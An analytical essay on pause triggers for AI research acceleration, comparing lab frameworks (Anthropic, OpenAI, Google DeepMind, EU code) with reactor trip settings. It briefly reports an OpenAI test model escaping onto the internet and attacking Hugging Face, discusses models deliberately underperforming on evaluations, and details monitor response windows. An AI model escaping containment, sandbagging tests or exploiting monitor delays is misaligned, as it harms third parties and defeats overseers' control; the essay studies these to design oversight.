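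The margin must allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests miss some of its capabilities, and that the safeguards don't work. Engineers combine similar errors to calculate a reactor's trip setting, but the code prescribes neither a size for the margin nor a formula. A company that finds the risk unacceptable must not proceed with the model. It may have to restrict or withdraw one that is already on the market, and must assess the risk again before going ahead. The company itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, although the AI Act also lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model.

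The code lists automating AI research among the capabilities that companies should consider but sets no threshold for it. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a separate document explaining how its practices align with the code and with California's law (OpenAI, 2026). The risk tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cover cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but AI research has no tier of its own.

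The table shows how the four sets of rules apply to AI research. An empty cell means the rules do not settle the point.

| Rules | Aim | Point at which the rules assume action | What the company measures | Action | Who may end a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keep catastrophic risk low | Twice the baseline rate of progress, observed or expected, or AI that could replace all its researchers | Rate of progress across models, with no warning level | More security, logging, testing and outside review; delay only in two competitive situations | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
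| OpenAI, April 2025 | Sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 speed for several months | Test scores, compared with indicator thresholds | Halt development until Critical safeguards exist | Leadership, which a board committee can overrule |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Reduce the risk of severe harm | Progress substantially above historical rates, or AI that could replace any team improving AI | Test scores, compared with alert thresholds | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use | |
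| EU code, July 2025 | Keep systemic risk acceptable | | The company's own risk tiers, less a margin of unstated size | Do not proceed; restrict or withdraw the model if necessary | The company, after a new assessment |

### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic is the first of these companies known to have declared that it had met a threshold for AI research. The declaration followed nine months of disagreement over the evidence.

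Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), appeared in August and covered the company's models as of July 15. According to Zinner's newsletter article on the case, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated that Anthropic's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered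 it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The central estimate is at the threshold, and the interval includes both a modest speed-up and one well past the threshold. Readers cannot narrow the interval themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster, as METR's *Independent Assessment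 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings with the US securities regulator had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner traced one paragraph through three versions:

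| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| October 26, 2026 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| November 2, 2026 | It had missed such an acceleration in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 10, 2026 | It had determined that it met the threshold |

Anthropic based the determination on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. One day earlier, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. It did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the whole programme.

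A company that waited for a clear trend in benchmark results would declare the crossing late, because those results lag behind the research that produced them. Acting on a forecast can reduce this delay, but a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen. Anthropic did not state which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

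The practical consequences were also unclear. Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" and promised further reports. It must have outsiders review significantly redacted Risk Reports on models that it concludes have crossed the threshold, but it had not reached that conclusion about Mythos 5.2. Its commitment to delay extends to models that it will "imminently develop", but only if there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. The declaration could therefore leave the pace of development unchanged.

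Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These measurements would make later judgements easier to check. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

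### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

OpenAI reached a Critical threshold for cybersecurity, not for AI research, and it stopped some work. Under its framework, a model is Critical if it can, without human guidance, discover and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many" well-protected critical systems in real use. Zero-day exploits are attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

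A dispute over this definition began in July 2026, after an OpenAI model under test had escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how its threshold worked. Fortune also reported the view that the threshold might require a more severe flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system. The words "all severity levels" and "many" in the definition allow either reading. OpenAI was treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High.

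In early August, OpenAI's tests of a different model, Astra, showed large gains in programming and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. It took these steps while still uncertain, and formally rated Astra Critical on September 1, 25 days after the announcement, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains.

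OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated August 18, describes a wider slowdown. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it tested smaller ones. A significant number of Astra workloads also remained paused, but others had resumed because they met the new rules, and OpenAI never halted all development. It gave conditions for resuming, such as stronger isolation from the internet and more evidence of aligned behaviour, but it set no numerical test and did not say who would decide.

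In the August monitoring system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces concerning activity. If a critical security boundary seems to have been breached, on-call staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a model could keep working for an hour after the system surfaces the activity. Monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it watches.

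OpenAI tightened part of this in November. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), models now train without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order, not counting the time taken to decide.

### The models that the government had withdrawn

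The US government imposed the only forced withdrawal on record, and it did not do so under any developer's framework. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1.

An executive order the same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. According to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, the result was a licensing system in practice.

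A reactor's owner can look up in advance which readings require a shutdown and who must authorize a restart. The Information reported that the Trump administration was still refusing in early November to release information about its testing framework. Outsiders therefore could not tell what level of ability would lead the government to block a model or let it return.

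## What the layered limits would be for an AI pause trigger

The companies' thresholds for AI research are mostly single values. Anthropic, for instance, treats a twofold acceleration as both the sign of danger and the point at which it acts, so any delay or measurement error would carry development past the threshold. Google DeepMind adds lower alert scores but has no rule for how much lower they should be. A pause trigger layered like a reactor's technical specifications would need three values: a safety limit on AI progress, an analytical limit at which the halt has to begin, and a setting, which is the test score or other reading at which someone orders the halt.

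Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) comes close to this design. It separates a threshold for dangerous capability from early warning signs. Under its proposal, companies would pause when the signs appear unless they already have protective measures in place.

### The safety limit

A reactor's safety limits protect its barriers, and the nearest equivalent to a barrier in AI research is people's oversight of the work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. It calls the difference between the oversight the research needs and the oversight it gets the "oversight gap". Automation can widen this gap, because AI systems produce more code and experiments to check while companies may keep fewer researchers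 who know the systems in detail. It can also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive logs and AI tools can help with checking.

The safety limit would be the point past which people can no longer count on detecting, correcting or stopping what AI research produces. Research could pass this point without doing harm, just as a fuel rod can survive under a film of steam.

Oversight inside a company does not guard against every danger. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* quotes Google DeepMind's description of the risk, which centres on misuse that could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. An August 2026 report on automated AI research from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, adds the concentration of power. A company could understand and control its own research perfectly and still gain concentrated power.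 Reactors have several barriers, each with its own limit, and an AI rule might need the same.

The main objection to a safety limit is that no experiment has shown where it lies. *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on a workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found no consensus on whether AI progress will accelerate or level off. The experts started from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their dispute. An intelligence explosion may therefore be hard to detect in advance or to rule out.

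Defenders of a limit can answer that reactor limits also use stand-ins, such as boiling transition in place of cladding damage. An AI rule could likewise use a stand-in such as the research speed-up, *R*, the factor by which AI help accelerates AI research. With no help, *R* is 1.

This answer justifies choosing a marker but does not supply a number. The DNBR limits rest on hundreds or thousands of tests on heated copies of fuel bundles, and even the pressure limit has a supporting test at a higher pressure. A safety limit of *R* = 10 would have no such evidence.

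Companies could build part of the missing database by planting known errors in AI-written research, increasing the amount each reviewer has to check, and recording when reviewers start to miss more of the errors. Chan and colleagues propose reviewing afterward how well oversight worked, which they expect to take more effort than their other measures of oversight. Planted errors would only cover mistakes the experimenters had thought of. They would be of little use for studying systems that hide their errors on purpose, or errors that no reviewer can understand, which are the cases that matter most.

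A better stand-in may be the edge of the tested range. The 785 psig limit for BWRs was set this way, and plants moved it when new tests extended the range. The AI safety limit would likewise be the fastest pace of research at which people have shown that their oversight still works, and nobody would have to know where the danger begins. But the limit would probably be close to the present pace, so a company might have to stop soon because of a lack of tests rather than any sign of trouble.

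### The analytical limit

*R* would keep rising between the order to halt and the actual stop, so the halt has to begin below the safety limit. Most of the delay would probably come from people making decisions. OpenAI's staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But the company took 25 days to settle Astra's Critical rating, though it paused some work at the start. A halt that needed several companies or governments to agree would take longer.

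Some progress would also continue after the stop, because researchers would still have untried ideas and models already in use might keep working on them. The reactor counterpart is decay heat, which continues after shutdown and destroyed the core at Three Mile Island.

The size of the overshoot depends on how long one generation of AI takes to produce the next. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) calls this the generation time and describes it as pivotal to the growth. If the halt takes a month, at most one new generation can arrive after the order when each takes six months to produce, but about four can when each takes a week. In IFP's most worrying scenario, jumps as large as the gain in hacking ability that came with Anthropic's Claude Mythos would arrive every week or even every day. A halt that took a month to arrange would then do little good.

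Critics can object that the scenarios, unlike the defined set of events for a reactor, have no natural worst case. In some models of an intelligence explosion, ability becomes infinite at a finite date, so no halt triggered close enough to that date would be fast enough.

Reactor engineers do not cover every imaginable event either. Watts Bar relies on a backup system if the reactor fails to trip at all. A rule for AI could likewise cover growth only up to some worst credible rate. The Forethought paper gives some support for leaving out growth toward an asymptote, which it finds harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. It also describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote, which a rule could reasonably cover. The weak point is choosing the worst credible rate, because the fastest trend in AI research ability is about a year old, whereas reactor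 engineers had decades of operating experience to guide them.

### The setting, with invented numbers

The setting has to allow for measurement error and for the time between evaluations, because *R* might cross the dangerous value the day after a test. The quantities in this example are invented:

- The safety limit is *R* = 10.
- *D*, the time in which *R* doubles, is 4 months.
- *L*, the delay between the order and the stop, is 1 month.
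- *I*, the interval between evaluations, is 1 month.
- *u*, the measurement error, is 1.5, so the true *R* may be up to 1.5 times the reading.

The formula is:

setting = safety limit × 2^(−(*L* + *I*)/*D*) ÷ *u*

| Step | Calculation | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | Chosen | 10 |
| Analytical limit, where the halt must begin | 10 × 2^(−1/4) | 8.4 |
| Highest true value that one evaluation may miss | 8.4 × 2^(−1/4) | 7.1 |
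| Setting | 7.1 ÷ 1.5 | 4.7 |

In the worst case, a test gives a reading just under the setting of 4.7 when the true *R* is 7.1, and development continues. A month later *R* is 8.4, the next test result exceeds the setting, and someone orders the halt. Development stops a month after that, when *R* reaches 10. If *R* doubled every 2 months instead of every 4, the setting would have to be 3.3. If work already under way raised *R* by 20 percent after the stop, the setting in the 4-month case would fall from 4.7 to 3.9.

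A test that read 1.5 times too high would instead trigger a halt at a true *R* of 3.1, almost seven months before the safety limit was reached. A needless reactor trip stops electricity generation for a day or more. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay economic growth, new technologies and cures for diseases, so a needless pause of several months might do considerable harm.

The setting would be much lower if institutions were slow. It would be 2.0 if the halt took six months to arrange, or if evaluations came six months apart. METR put the pace of AI progress in October 2026 at about that multiple of the earlier trend. A rule with monthly tests and a rehearsed halt could let development continue longer than a rule with neither, which gives companies their own reason to make halts quick.

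*AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay on enforcing an AI pause, sets the threshold by time instead of by ability. It follows the former nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least one year away from having a bomb. The essay proposes holding AI at a level from which a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to reach gravely dangerous abilities. Even if that estimate is badly wrong, a three-year target should still leave governments at least one year to react.

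In the invented example, a warning of one year would put the setting at 0.8, below the value of *R* with no help from AI. The rule would therefore require a halt on its first day and then a rollback. The essay accepts this consequence. Its author's instinct is to destroy the weights (the trained numbers that make up a model) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. The essay would also restrict AI chips, which would lengthen *D* and so permit a higher setting.

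### When growth speeds up

The formula assumes *D* stays constant, but in an intelligence explosion the growth rate rises. Suppose *D* falls steadily from 4 months to 2 during the two months between the missed test and the stop. *R* would then go through 0.69 doublings instead of 0.5 and reach 11.4, past the safety limit. The setting should have been 4.1 instead of 4.7.

Estimating *D* with old data can cause a larger error, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides a real example. The study tested how well models design experiments and interpret the results. It gave each model eight research problems and had a separate, fixed coding agent run the experiments on a single chip, with a budget of 40 hours of computing. It also recruited 24 human experts for the same tasks and used the best expert attempt at each as the baseline. The main score is a compute multiplier, so a model that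 reaches the expert's result in half the computing time scores 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since. If a rule-maker had used the 14-month doubling time in the formula, with the example's other numbers, the setting would have been 6.0. *R* could then have reached 14.4 before development stopped, because it was doubling every 3 months. The correct setting for that rate is 4.2.

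The multiplier measures only one part of research, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and are not recommended settings. They also understate the difficulty, because the new doubling time is uncertain. Its 95 percent interval is 1.7 to 5.0 months, which corresponds to settings from 2.9 to 5.1, and reactor practice would be to use the cautious end. A break in a trend becomes visible only after several later models have come out, so a rule based on the best-fitting trend would have kept the old margin for months after it had become too small.

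Forecasts are just as sensitive to the doubling time. When Jaffe and Sherburn put theirs into an existing forecasting model, its probability that better research judgement alone could drive runaway growth rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation.

Another measure from the same study, the quality of the models' final results regardless of how much computing they used, doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Other evidence from 2026 is also split. According to IFP, Anthropic's own benchmarks put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI had found no speed-up as of August. A rule-maker therefore has to choose which quantity to call *R* before estimating how fast it grows.

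TasteVal also helps estimate *u*. The 95 percent interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true value could be 1.9 times the reading. With that error, the setting in the first example would be 3.7. Most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, since a model's score can differ between tasks by orders of magnitude. Repeating the same eight tasks would hardly reduce it, just as using four neutron detectors does not correct an error that cold water causes in all of them.

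Some errors push in a known direction, and reactor engineers add such errors in full. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it became about 1.4 times as efficient, though the interval for that gain includes no gain. An evaluator who does too little to bring out a model's ability will get readings that are too low. Clean tasks, such as those with a known scoring method, make readings too high. On four tasks, hiding the scoring method from two models roughly halved their multipliers. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, but it suggests that ordinary research is harder for them.

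### Which variable to measure

| Variable | Can people measure it? | Does it track the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed-up | Poorly, because it requires an estimate of how fast research would go without AI | Closely |
| Length of task that models can finish | Fairly well, until models outgrow the tests | Loosely, because it reflects engineering more than judgement |
| Share of research that AI does | Roughly, from staff time, headcount and spending | Loosely until the share is high, then very steeply |
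| Training compute | Well, from chips and data centres | Weakly, because algorithms improve |

Research speed-up is the natural choice, but even the people who see all the data describe it inconsistently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some components were becoming automated with people still involved. The news site Decrypt reported that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

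Both statements could be true. AI may help a great deal while other inputs to research become scarcer, leaving the overall trend unchanged. The pace could also have changed since the report. An outsider cannot tell which explanation is right, and a trigger that depends on the answer would be open to dispute when it was needed.

Task length is easier to write into a rule. For example, development could stop when models complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person two months. IFP estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete doubles roughly every seven months. But task length is a poor measure of research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, and a self-sustaining process would need that ability most.

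Tests of research taste give conflicting results. Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal, where the problem is given. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents read the literature of several fields up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared the proposals with papers that people in the same fields published in 2026. The agents fell well short, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six models propose and rank 415 experiments based on recent papers. It did not show that the models' top choices were better than the experiments they had written first.

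Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 solutions submitted by models and found none with a truly new component. The human experts' solutions contained none either, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the feedback loop is far from closing.

These tests are therefore more like a reactor's separate trips on flux, pressure and coolant flow, any one of which can shut it down, than like the four voting channels of a single trip. Requiring a majority of the tests to agree would let the model's weaker abilities delay a pause, while letting any one test trigger it would cause more needless pauses.

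The share of research that AI does has a different defect. Suppose that AI did its share instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one step after another. The speed-up could not exceed:

1 ÷ (1 − share automated)

The maximum is 2 at a share of 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 20 at 95 percent. A survey accurate to five percentage points could not distinguish the example's safety limit from twice that value. IFP cites a simple METR forecast that AI will do more than 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032, and at that share the maximum rises even more steeply.

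Training compute is the easiest quantity to verify because, according to *AI Breakout Time*, a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it builds only about 60 a year. But compute is a poor warning sign. The experimental efficiency that TasteVal measures rose about 85-fold between GPT-4 and Opus 5.5, so a fixed amount of compute now goes much further. *AI Breakout Time* rejects compute caps as the definition of a threshold for a similar reason, but keeps chip limits to slow growth. Compute is therefore more useful as the counterpart of the control rods, which a halt acts on, than as the measurement that triggers one.

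Chan and colleagues recommend combining measures because none is sufficient alone. They would be worried, for example, if companies used AI for more high-stakes decisions while reviewers found more defects in its work. The overtemperature trip, which lowers the permitted power when the pressure falls, suggests one way to combine measures. An AI trigger could lower the permitted *R* when audits showed that more errors were escaping review. Its designers would have to choose the constants without experiments like those that determine the constants in the reactor formula.

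### What a reactor does not do

Measuring a reactor's pressure does not change it, but a model may recognise a test and deliberately do worse. The Argon report has a section on this possibility in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. Deliberate underperformance always makes the reading too low, and *u* cannot cover this error if *u* is estimated from the scatter between runs. Evaluators can rely partly on measures that need no cooperation from the model, such as how researchers spend their time or how quickly successive models improve. These measures tend to lag, which affects the setting in the same way as a longer interval between tests.

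Reactor designers treat a channel without power as tripped. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight TasteVal tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data, and the results were nearly the same when they left that task out for every model. Treating refusals as missing data is reasonable in a benchmark, but in a pause trigger, a missing score from the strongest model should probably count toward a halt.

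Other doubts concern the nuclear comparison itself. *AI Breakout Time* points out that a pound of enriched uranium does not speed up enrichment of the next, while each AI model helps to build its successor. It therefore expects the last fifth of the way to dangerous abilities to go faster than the fifth before it. This weakens comparisons with weapons material more than comparisons with a reactor, because a chain reaction also feeds itself, as in the startup fault analysed for Watts Bar.

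But engineers can calculate how the heating of the fuel ends that surge. A surge in AI research may also slow without intervention. IFP mentions shortages of data and the possibility that full automation would only keep progress on its present trend. Nobody has measured such effects well enough to rely on them in a calculation.

An AI pause also differs from a reactor trip because AI companies compete. If one company stops, its rivals can overtake it, whereas a trip at one reactor does not raise the pressure in another. *AI Breakout Time* estimates that models with publicly available weights are six to eight months behind the leading models. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his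 newsletter that the signatories included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

IFP found the word "pacing" vague and proposed a conditional version. Governments would specify which kinds of automated research are dangerous and set thresholds for them. Once a threshold was passed, they would encourage companies to move staff and computing power to safety research or to spreading existing AI. IFP argues that this could unite people who disagree about the future, because much of their disagreement is about how large a speed-up is possible. For example, someone who expects *R* never to reach 4.7 gives up little by agreeing to stop there.

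The argument is good, but measurement error weakens it. In the example, a reading of 4.7 can occur when the true value is 3.1, so the sceptic also has to accept some risk of a needless halt. A stronger reason to agree early may be IFP's expectation that if serious harm appeared first, politicians under public pressure might choose cruder measures, such as a ban on AI data centres.

### Who orders the halt and who ends it

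Section 50.36 requires a reactor's protective devices to act automatically. The decisions to pause described so far all depended on people, which lengthens *L*. With *R* doubling every 4 months, each extra month of deliberation lowers the safe setting by 16 percent. People deciding in the middle of a race also have strong reasons to doubt the reading, whereas a bistable switches automatically at its setpoint.

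An automatic halt would be hard to accept if false alarms were frequent and costly. Making the halt a default that people can reverse could address this. When a reading passed the setting, the specified research would stop, and *R* would no longer be rising while people decided whether to resume. OpenAI already does this on a small scale when a model in training reaches the internet. The NRC's Part 53 is less strict, since it does not require automatic action.

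After a safety limit violation, only the NRC can let a reactor restart, whereas AI companies mostly decide for themselves when to resume. An outside body making that decision would need expertise that governments largely lack. IFP recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year and more authority to advise officials and companies. The center's role would still be advisory, and the power to keep a company's research stopped would probably need a new law.

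A restart would also require different evidence. Pressure and power fall after a reactor trips, so the reactor can return to its normal range once its owner has shown that it is sound, as at Oyster Creek. *R* would stay roughly where it was at the halt, because the models and the knowledge would still exist. It could rise during the pause if someone published a better algorithm, in which case *AI Breakout Time* proposes lowering the permitted level and destroying the models above it.

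Restarting would therefore be more like the change at Hope Creek, where new fuel tests justified a wider limit, than a return to normal operation. Developers would have to show that oversight works at the higher speed. If they could not, the regulator would have to choose between an indefinite halt and deleting models until *R* fell below the setting.
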